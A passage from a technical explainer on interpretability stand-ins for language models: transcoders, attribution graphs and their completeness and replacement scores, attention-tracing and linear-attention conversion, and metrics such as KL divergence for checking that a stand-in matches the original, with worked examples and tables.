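Replacing the last five layers barely lowered scores. Replacing all twelve lowered them by between 4 and 11.5 percentage points, although the CLTs explained about 90% of the variance in the original MLP outputs. In the last column, the CLT replaced the MLP outputs only at the position that CLIP uses to summarise the image. The original MLP layers still processed all the image patches, so the good scores in that column are weak evidence about full replacement.

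When errors compound, a small improvement in reconstruction can matter a lot. In the version of CLIP with smaller patches, a CLT that explained 91% of the variance on ImageNet-100 lost 13.6 points under full replacement, while one that explained 95% lost only 1.2. The two CLTs used different activation functions, which may account for some of the difference. When all layers were replaced in the version with larger patches, per-layer transcoders were slightly more accurate than CLTs on all three collections, so cross-layer connections did not help there.

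Researchers can instead train transcoders end to end, on the model's final output, so that training penalises errors that build up across layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with their own method, which splits the original model's weight matrices into simple pieces. They replaced all four MLP layers of a four-layer language model together. At the same sparsity, transcoders trained layer by layer raised the loss more than the weight pieces did. That gap disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, but the transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on. An AI judge rated transcoder features trained layer by layer about as coherent as the weight pieces, but rated those trained end to end as less coherent. End-to-end training may therefore produce a more accurate stand-in that is harder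 to interpret.

### The local replacement model

Because the full replacement model departs so far from the original, Ameisen and colleagues trace computations in the local replacement model, which they correct for one prompt. They build it in four steps:

1. Run the original on the prompt. At every layer and position, record the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors, and the input and output of the MLP layer.
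2. Compute the transcoder features from the recorded inputs, so that no transcoder receives another's mistakes.
3. Turn the recorded attention patterns and divisors into constants, which makes attention and normalisation linear.
4. At every layer and position, subtract the transcoder's output ŷ from the recorded MLP output y, and add the difference back as a constant error term.

Including the error term makes each MLP contribution ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, so every layer receives the same input as in the original model, and the final logits match. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions.

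This exact match holds for any transcoder, however bad, so it is not evidence that the transcoder captures how the MLP layers work. If we set every decoder vector to zero, ŷ would be zero and the error terms would contain the entire MLP output. The copy would still reproduce the original's logits exactly, but we would learn nothing from it about the MLP layers.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the error terms are specific to one prompt. The guarantee also no longer holds if researchers change a feature's activation. In the original model, that change could alter attention patterns, divisors and the part of the MLP output that the transcoder misses, but in the copy all three stay constant.

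### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model contribute to one another and to the output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The arrow from feature s to feature t has this weight:

weight = aₛ · (dₛ · J · eₜ)

Here aₛ is the activation of feature s, dₛ is its decoder vector and eₜ is the encoder vector of feature t. The matrix J combines all the linear routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. With a CLT, researchers sum this product over all the layers that s writes to before t reads. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the per-layer form for a version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images and text.

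The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Researchers can therefore trace the output backwards, checking where each node's input came from. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated features that promote each word's first letter, and these activated features that promote "DAG". The word "National" had little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

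Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one ends there. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one disguised request for malware, and in the graph for that request, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

A concept can also seem to be missing from the original model when only the transcoder lacks it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", which continue with "is" or "are" depending on how many animals remain. Features for the number 1 turned up more often than features for higher numbers. The researchers could not tell whether the models represent low numbers specially or the transcoders had missed the higher ones.

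Conversely, a transcoder may divide one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand into "supernodes", which makes graphs readable but depends on the researcher's judgement. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available, but the number of weight pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, however many were available. A larger transcoder may therefore add features mainly by splitting concepts more finely.

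### How much of the computation a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph's influence passes through features instead of error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give exact formulas for both. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the graph has only these arrows:

| Target | Source | Weight | Share of target's input |
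|---|---|---|---|
| "France" feature | token "France" | +4 | 0.80 |
| "France" feature | error node | +1 | 0.20 |
| "capital city" feature | token "capital" | +3 | 0.75 |
| "capital city" feature | error node | −1 | 0.25 |
| logit for "Paris" | "France" feature | +6 | 0.60 |
| logit for "Paris" | "capital city" feature | +2 | 0.20 |
| logit for "Paris" | error node | +2 | 0.20 |

We calculate each weight's share by dividing its absolute value by the sum of the absolute values for the same target. A path's influence is the product of the shares along it.

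The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features alone. The path through the "France" feature carries 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 and the one through the "capital city" feature carries 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, so the replacement score is 0.63. The other 0.37 starts at error nodes.

The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The logit has a weight of 1, and the features have weights of 0.60 and 0.20:

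completeness = (1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.20) = 1.43 / 1.80 ≈ 0.79

For a large graph, researchers put the shares into a matrix A and compute A + A² + A³ + …, which adds up the influence of paths of every length.

Completeness gives partial credit for each well-explained step, while the replacement score counts only paths with no error nodes. Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four.

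This probably explains the difference between the two kinds of transcoder in an example from Ameisen and colleagues. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With 10 million features each, the transcoders gave these scores:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT and per-layer transcoders explain almost the same share of each step, but paths in per-layer graphs usually have more steps. As a rough check, we can raise each completeness score to the power of the average path length in the capital-cities analogy (2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders). This gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. Much of the CLT's advantage thus seems to come from its shorter paths. These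 make its account of the original model more accurate only if the original's computation also follows them, which neither score measures.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph. They rank nodes by influence on the output, keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of that influence, and then keep the arrows that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one arrow in 500. When researchers score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. In the "Paris" example, removing the "capital city" feature lowers the replacement score from 0.63 to 0.48 and completeness from 0.79 to 0.68. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A graph small enough to read can therefore leave out much of what the transcoder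 explained.

### Work in 2026 on better and broader replacement

Zhuo and colleagues tried to shrink the error nodes by distributing active features more efficiently. When they allowed ten active features in every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers, the CLT left about 5% to 12% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, instead allows 360 active features per token across the whole model and selects those with the largest total output. After training, layer 16 had about 14 active features per token and the last layer had fewer than one.

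| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a sparsity penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Sharing the budget reduced the unexplained variance by only half a percentage point but raised the replacement score by 0.04. The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its extra active features, which give influence more paths around error nodes. Replacement scores are therefore hard to compare between transcoders with different numbers of active features.

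Larger transcoders would approximate MLP layers better, but the improvement is slow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of available features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. If the trend for available features continued far beyond the fourfold range they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 75 times as many. Their figures also exclude tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which are the first in a sequence. First tokens often serve as attention sinks, so a full replacement model would have to handle them well.

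In image generators, replacement has so far been partial. Mazur and colleagues used transcoders in the first 16 of the 57 blocks of FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. These blocks keep separate streams for text and image. In pruned graphs that explain a feature in the text stream, other features supplied 84% of its input. For a feature in the image stream, other features supplied only 46%, and error nodes supplied 30%.

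Mazur and colleagues tested their findings without a full replacement model. When they altered a feature, they ran a transcoder only in the MLP layer that contained it and left the rest of the generator unchanged, so errors could not build up across transcoders. Suppressing a group of cat features in the text stream removed the cat from 72% of the pictures when done during the first two steps, but from none when done during the last two.

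## Freezing, sparsifying or linearising attention

Transcoders work on one position at a time, so even perfect ones would leave attention unexplained. Each attention head determines which positions to read from and what to copy from them.

Queries and keys settle where to look. In symbols, a head at position i gives position j this score and this weight:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all k up to i)

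Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the normalised residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights into one matrix. The values settle what to copy:

output(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) · W_OV · xⱼ

The matrix W_OV combines the value weights with the weights that write the result back to the residual stream. Researchers call the two parts of an attention head the QK circuit and the OV circuit. When the attention weights A(i, j) are fixed, the OV circuit is linear and easy to trace. The QK circuit is harder to trace because it multiplies two residual-stream vectors together and then normalises the results across positions so that the weights sum to one.

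Researchers simplify attention by freezing the attention weights and studying only the OV circuit, by splitting the heads into many smaller ones of which only a few are active, or by replacing softmax with a function that is linear in transformed queries and keys.

### What frozen attention leaves out

A local replacement model treats every attention weight A(i, j) as a constant, so its attribution graph cannot explain those weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same limit in the general formula for tracing features through transcoders.

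Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. They also found many prompts for which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and published two of them.

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Language models do this by induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating what followed it. This takes two steps of attention. First, a head copies information about "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token that follows it. Then, at the second "Aunt", an induction head searches for a token that came after "Aunt", finds "Sally" and copies it. The attribution graph shows direct arrows from "Sally" features to the output "Sally" but doesn't show the search, so it doesn't explain why the model repeated "Sally"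 rather than another word from the prompt. Older methods had already explained induction in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that this case could count as a step backwards.

The other failure involves a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this mainly to the "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The researchers could only guess how attention used them.

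A graph can also mislead readers about which parts of a prompt mattered, because it omits the effect of words that only redirect attention, as "National" probably did in the acronym example.

### Tracing attention scores to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to both prompts. Their method uses the fact that the score, before softmax, is linear in each of its two vectors. If we write both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

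score(i, j) = sum over all pairs of (query-side feature)ᵀ · W_QK · (key-side feature)

A bias and a reconstruction error on each side add a few more terms. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 feature pairs, so the researchers rank them by size and read the largest. They also compute how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, because a score matters only if the head carried something relevant.

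On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that brought "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attended to the earlier token both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had added the aunt-or-uncle information at "Sally" by matching "first name" features there with title features at "Aunt". To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the important heads (3% to 10% of all heads) without changing those features' other effects. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. When the researchers also froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending.

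On the multiple-choice question, the important heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

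In a third example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour and compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected. Similar features on "banana" sent information forward in both cases, but through different heads. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in only the queries of these heads flipped the answer to "No". A graph that adds up all heads would show much the same arrow in both cases.

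The method explains attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 5 and there is only one other position. If that position scores 4, "Sally" receives 73% of the attention, but if it scores 7, "Sally" receives 12%. A full explanation must therefore also cover the positions that received less attention, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones.

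Information can pass between two transcoder features several layers apart along many paths through successive attention heads, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the distance. To keep every path one head long, the researchers replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer. They also lost the linear tracing through MLP layers that transcoders allow, so arrows that pass through an MLP layer may hold only for the prompt at hand.

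*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features. Each term becomes a rule that if feature a occurs and feature b occurs later, a certain output feature becomes more or less likely.

### Replacing heads with many sparse ones

Feature pairs are easiest to read when each head does one thing, but most heads do not. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite an attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90% of them. They attribute this to attention superposition, in which one head takes part in several unrelated operations and one operation can be spread over several heads. Attention superposition is still a hypothesis, as is superposition in MLP layers. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress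 on Attention*, describe several attempts at Anthropic to study it, and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting.

He and colleagues do for attention what a transcoder does for an MLP layer. Their low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) reads the same input as an attention layer and learns to reproduce its output, but with thousands of small heads. Each small head copies a single number:

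z(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) · (w_V · xⱼ)

layer output at i = sum of z(i) · w_O over the K heads with the largest z(i)

The vector w_V selects one direction to read and w_O gives one direction to write, whereas an ordinary head reads and writes dozens of directions together. Only the K most active heads at each position contribute. These are the sizes He and colleagues used per layer:

| Original model | Original heads | Lorsa heads | Active per token | Separate QK circuits | Original parameters | Lorsa parameters |
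|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 | 2.25 million | 18 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 | 64 million | 512 million |

Groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one QK circuit. He and colleagues would have preferred a separate one-dimensional QK circuit for every head, but accuracy dropped sharply when they made the queries and keys smaller. Apparently, what a head copies can be split into single directions, but choosing which tokens to attend to requires many dimensions. Lorsa makes attention patterns easier to interpret, but they are still nonlinear because it keeps softmax.

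Lorsa recovered several known kinds of attention head, including induction heads and attention sinks, often in a narrower form. One Lorsa head performed induction only for the word "you", a function that two original heads in Pythia shared almost equally. About a quarter of the learned heads were spread over several original ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, on the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carried the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so together they identified the number as 36.

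In an automated test of how well a unit's activity can be predicted from a description of the unit, Lorsa heads beat sparse autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons, lost 3 and tied 15. Lorsa is therefore about as readable as sparse autoencoders, and it also covers how information moves. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that many of Lorsa's parameters are dead, meaning that they never contribute. Starting each group of Lorsa heads from the directions that the original head uses removed most of these dead parameters and improved accuracy.

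With Lorsa for attention and transcoders for MLP layers, researchers can replace every layer of a model with sparse parts. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, added these Complete Replacement Models to its *Llamascopium* software in February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone draw attribution graphs from them for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. These graphs show attention units as separate nodes alongside the transcoder features, whereas earlier graphs had only arrows through frozen heads. Full replacement can also introduce errors in more places. Kamath and colleagues had tried a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers but dropped it because errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs.

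Sparsity can also indicate which attention layers are easy to replace. In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) replaced attention layers in DeiT, a family of transformers that classify images, with Mamba or LSTM modules, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running memory. They trained each module to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced. In the sparse version of this distillation, the original model first learns to drop image patches it no longer needs. The substitute then trains on the same remaining patches, so any difference in output comes from how the two combine patches, not which patches they receive. Finally, the substitute learns to choose patches itself.

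Layers with sparser attention lost less accuracy when replaced, and making the original model's attention sparser narrowed the accuracy gap further. Ren and colleagues could replace all attention layers effectively in small DeiT models, but the gap was clearer in larger ones. An LSTM's memory is no easier to interpret than an attention pattern, so these models are of little use as stand-ins. The advice to start with the sparsest layers still carries over, though the evidence for it so far comes only from image classifiers.

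### Linear attention as a running state

Ordinary attention has to keep every earlier key and value, because each new query must be compared with all of them. Linear attention removes this need. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, derive it from softmax attention, which computes the following at position t (leaving out a constant scaling of the scores):

oₜ = (sum over i of exp(qₜ · kᵢ) · vᵢ) / (sum over i of exp(qₜ · kᵢ))

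The exponential binds the query to each key. Suppose we can find a function φ, a feature map, that turns queries and keys into new vectors such that

exp(q · k) ≈ φ(q) · φ(k)

The numerator is then a sum of vᵢ · (φ(kᵢ) · φ(qₜ)). Since φ(qₜ) is the same in every term, we can move it outside the sum:

numerator = (v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ) · φ(qₜ) = Sₜ · φ(qₜ)

The matrix Sₜ no longer depends on the query. The model can update it at each token and discard the key and value:

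Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ

The denominator can be computed the same way, from a running sum of φ(kᵢ), though Raje and colleagues leave it out. No finite-length feature map reproduces the exponential exactly, because exp(q · k) = 1 + q · k + (q · k)²/2 + … has infinitely many terms. This makes it hard to produce attention patterns as sharp with linear attention as with softmax.

The fixed size of Sₜ is a more serious limit. For a head with 128-dimensional keys and values and a φ of the same length, Sₜ holds 16,384 numbers. After 32,768 tokens, softmax attention would have stored about 8.4 million, or 512 times as many. Linear attention must therefore lose information. Suppose keys have two dimensions, values are single numbers, and φ leaves keys unchanged. Storing the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 3 under (0, 1) gives S = (5, 3). The keys are at right angles, so the query (1, 0) returns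 exactly 5. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes S to (11, 11), and the same query now returns 11. In two dimensions, only two keys can be at right angles to each other, so any further key interferes with at least one of them.

Newer designs control what gets lost. Some multiply the old state by a number below one at each step, so old information fades. Others use the delta rule, which first works out what the state already returns for the new key and stores only the difference:

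Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β · (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) · kₜᵀ

With β = 1 in our example, the state returns 5.4 for the third key before the update, so the rule adds only the 4.6 needed to reach 10. S becomes (7.76, 6.68). The third key now returns exactly 10. The first key returns 7.76, which is still wrong but closer to 5 than in the earlier calculation.

Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, compared seven designs by converting the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same training. They then hid a pass-key in texts of different lengths and asked for it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four designs, by length in tokens:

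| Design | What happens to old information | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Kept and added to | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RetNet | Fades at a fixed rate | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | Corrected by the delta rule | 98.8 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Fades as needed and is corrected | 99.4 | 97.8 | 81.8 | 29.8 |

With a long random identifier in place of the pass-key, even Gated DeltaNet scored only 16.4% at 512 tokens. Haller and colleagues attribute the collapse to saturated states. Testing at unfamiliar lengths may explain part of the collapse, since they describe training on 512-token sequences, but plain linear attention failed even at that length.

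### How researchers convert a trained model

Most conversions to linear attention are meant to make models faster and reduce their memory use, rather than to help researchers understand them. Researchers usually train each linear-attention layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces, then train the whole model to match the original's next-token probabilities. LoLCATs (2024), an early version, transferred attention layer by layer and then made small, low-rank adjustments to the weights. RADLADS (2025) also matches the original's probabilities on a fixed collection of text, and adds some supervised fine-tuning.

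Training on fixed text doesn't prepare the converted model for its own mistakes. When it writes a wrong token, the error enters the running state and affects every later prediction. Transcoder errors in a full replacement model build up in a similar way, but across layers instead of tokens. Raje and colleagues saw converted models lapse into repetition or unrelated prose during long answers.

Their own method, On-Policy Attention Linearization (OPAL), adds training on text that the converted model writes itself. They replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, with Gated DeltaNet and kept every fourth layer as it was. Training took four steps and about 3 billion tokens:

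1. Match each new layer's output to the original's (100 million tokens).
2. Match next-token probabilities on texts of 4,000 tokens (600 million).
3. Do the same on texts of 32,000 tokens (300 million).
4. Let the converted model write, have the original compute its own probabilities for every token, and reduce the KL divergence between the two (2 billion). Answers start at 512 tokens and double in length, up to 32,000, whenever progress stalls.

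For comparison, the earlier method Zebra-Llama used 9 to 11 billion tokens. At long contexts, OPAL's models need about a quarter as much memory for past tokens as the original and process about twice as much text per second.

### What conversion costs

Raje and colleagues tested earlier converted models alongside their own. The mathematics score averages eight results on problems ranging from school level to the AIME, a hard American competition. The retrieval score measures how well a model finds hidden items in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

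| Converted model | Method | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, converted | Retrieval, original | Retrieval, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | RADLADS | 49.0 | 10.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Zebra-Llama | 36.0 | 21.6 | 99.8 | 67.9 |
| HypeNet-5B | HALO | 58.5 | 6.4 | 99.9 | 58.0 |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | OPAL | 81.1 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| OPAL-MiMo | OPAL | 77.3 | 72.2 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

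The methods started from different models and trained for different lengths of time, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training. In a controlled comparison, the converted Qwen3-4B solved 33.3% of the 2024 AIME problems after 400 million tokens of the last step, on-policy training. The same converted model solved 17.1% after equally long training on existing text, and 17.5% after training on answers written by the original model. Most of the difference must come from who wrote the text the model trained on.

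The averages hide differences that matter in a stand-in. OPAL-Qwen3 keeps 83% of the original's mathematics score, but on the 2024 AIME it falls from 73.8% to 52.5% on single attempts. OPAL-MiMo seems to match its original on retrieval, but on the longest texts it does better than the original when it has to answer several queries (100% against 76.2%) and worse when it has to tell several keys apart (83.8% against 92.8%). Someone who only wants a faster model can welcome the higher score, but both differences are failures to resemble the original.

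A much smaller conversion shows that a model can lose a specific ability while the standard measures look good. Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base on one rented GPU. After layerwise training and 57 million tokens of end-to-end training, the converted model's loss was only 0.128 above the original's. But its score on C-Eval, a Chinese-language multiple-choice test, fell from 50.6% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

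To find out why, Bao wrote 161 new questions and asked each of them four times, rotating the options so that the right answer appeared under every letter. A model that knows the answer should follow it from letter to letter. The converted model chose "A" 81% of the time, and on 106 questions it gave the same letter in all four versions. Bao then trained it for 1,000 more steps, mostly on multiple-choice questions that the original answered correctly in every rotation. These are the results before and after:

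| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval score | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| Share of "A" answers | 81.1% | 58.5% |
| Same letter in all four versions | 106 of 161 | 47 of 161 |
| KL divergence from the original on ordinary text | 0.160 | 0.196 |

The repair was so short that it could hardly have taught the model the facts behind C-Eval, so the model had probably kept much of that knowledge but lost the ability to connect it to an answer letter. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues traced that connection to attention heads that locate the correct option. If Qwen3 works similarly, linearising attention damaged the step that freezing attention leaves unexplained. The repair also made the model less like the original on ordinary text, so ranking the two versions by that similarity alone would have favoured the unrepaired one, which is the worse stand-in for studying how models answer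 questions. Likelihood scores can similarly miss damage that appears only when a converted model writes freely, and Bao found that the final model's refusals were unstable.

Some of Bao's problems were simple mistakes that others could repeat. In two early versions, the attention weights supposedly copied from the original model were unrelated to it. In another run, low-precision number formats rounded small updates away, so a weight that started at 1.0 was still exactly 1.0 after 1,000 steps. Anyone who builds a converted model should check that copied weights match the original and that trainable weights change during training.

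### Linearising to understand a model

A few researchers have linearised attention to learn how a model works. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of vectors in which a hidden linear rule determines each vector from the one before. The rule differs between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the prompt. They suspected that the model does this by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

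The running state shows why linear attention could do this. Let Φ be a first guess at the rule, and sⱼ the vector at position j. If each key is the vector sⱼ₋₁ and each value is the error of the guess, scaled by a step size η, the state is

S = η · (sum over j of (sⱼ − Φsⱼ₋₁) · sⱼ₋₁ᵀ)

One step of gradient descent would make exactly this change to Φ. But the trained transformers used softmax, so the explanation works only if their attention layers behave roughly linearly.

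To test that, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs, and left the rest of the model unchanged. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer from the second onwards barely changed the model's error. The first layer could not be replaced this way because it copies each vector onto the following position, which requires the sharp patterns that softmax provides. Later layers use these copies to compare neighbours. The failed replacement supported their account as much as the successful ones did.

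Low error after a replacement does not prove that the layer performs gradient descent, and replacing layers one at a time cannot show how errors would combine. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also compared whole models with the proposed algorithm. They found that a transformer with seven attention layers improved over a sequence almost exactly as seven steps of the algorithm would. Their evidence comes from small models and artificial data. Friedman and colleagues, who simplified attention in transformers trained on bracket languages, also used small models and artificial data.

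## Measuring whether the outputs match

Before relying on a stand-in, researchers check how closely its outputs match the original's. They can compare the two models' next-token predictions, test scores or full answers. These measures often disagree, and a stand-in can score well on any of them and still differ from the original in the behaviour researchers want to study.

### Comparing next-token predictions

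To find the change in cross-entropy loss, researchers run both models on the same text and subtract the original's average loss from the stand-in's. Some report perplexity instead, which *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of training models on other models' predictions, defines as

perplexity = exp( −(log P(x₁) + log P(x₂) + … + log P(x_N)) / N )

The bracket contains the average loss over N tokens, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. GPT-2 Small's loss of 3.10 nats therefore corresponds to a perplexity of about 22.

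Loss and perplexity measure how well each model predicts the text, so two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. KL divergence compares the predictions directly. If p is the original's probability for each token and q is the stand-in's, then at one position

KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q)

The KL divergence from the original to the stand-in is the extra loss we would expect the stand-in to have if the original had written the text. It is never negative, whereas the change in loss can be. The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models all had a lower loss on OpenWebText than the originals, so they predicted that text better, but this doesn't show that they resembled the originals.

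Top-1 agreement ignores the probabilities and counts how often both models rank the same token first. Suppose the original is undecided about a request and would begin its answer with "Sorry" or "Sure". Here are two imaginary stand-ins:

| Model | Probability of "Sorry" | Probability of "Sure" | Loss if the text has "Sorry" | KL from the original | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 | |
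| Stand-in A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.18 | Yes |
| Stand-in B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.03 | No |

Stand-in A does better on loss and top-1 agreement, but B is much closer to the original in KL divergence. If the models always choose their most likely token, A always makes the same choice as the original in this example, and B never does. If they sample from their probabilities, as chatbots often do, the original refuses 60% of the time, B 48% and A 99%. Researchers should choose the measure that fits how people will use the model.

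KL divergence also depends on which model comes first. Suppose the original begins with "Sure" once in 10,000 tries and the stand-in does so once in 20. The stand-in is 500 times as likely to comply, but KL(p‖q), where p is the original and q is the stand-in, is only 0.05, because the formula weights each token by how likely the original is to choose it. Swapping the models gives 0.26. Anyone checking whether a stand-in does things the original almost never does should compute both.

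### What averages hide

Researchers usually average these measures over a large body of text, so a serious but rare failure barely affects them. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether the model refuses, and the stand-in's loss on each of those tokens is 5 nats higher. Five nats divide a probability by about 148, so if the original starts a refusal with 90% probability, the stand-in does so with 0.6%. It has almost stopped refusing, but its mean loss has risen by only

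5 / 10,000 = 0.0005

The smallest degradation from removing LayerNorm in any comparison with a control was about 0.009, 18 times as large. The failure would be just as hard to see in average KL divergence.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examines the same problem with a copying task. One string is all zeros, and the other is identical except for a 1 at the end. A model can copy the first correctly but get the last digit of the second wrong. As the strings get longer, its perplexity on the two becomes more similar, because the one wrong digit counts for less of the average. The result depends mainly on averaging, so it applies to many other measures too.

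A few extreme tokens can also make an average look far worse than the typical result. Baroni and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 10.2 million tokens of the unfiltered Pile and got these losses:

| Model | Mean | Median | Range containing 99.9% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.44 | 1.01 | 0 to 43.0 |
| LayerNorm removed | 130.22 | 1.09 | 0 to 48.6 |

Three of the 10,000 text samples caused nearly all of the difference in the means. They contained characters or character combinations absent from the fine-tuning text, such as a form feed after a line break. The loss on some tokens reached 5 million, and one such token raises the mean over the whole test by about 0.5. In one sample, a legal text, the model's losses were in the hundreds or thousands on the words of an ordinary sentence about issuing regulations.

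For most text, the median describes this model better than the mean. But neither the median nor the 99.9% range, which leaves out the worst token in every 2,000, would show that the model fails completely on certain inputs. The refusal failure above, which affects one token in 10,000, would also fall outside that range. Researchers therefore need to examine the worst tokens directly, which is how Baroni and colleagues found the cause of the failure they observed.

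### Agreement depends on the prompts

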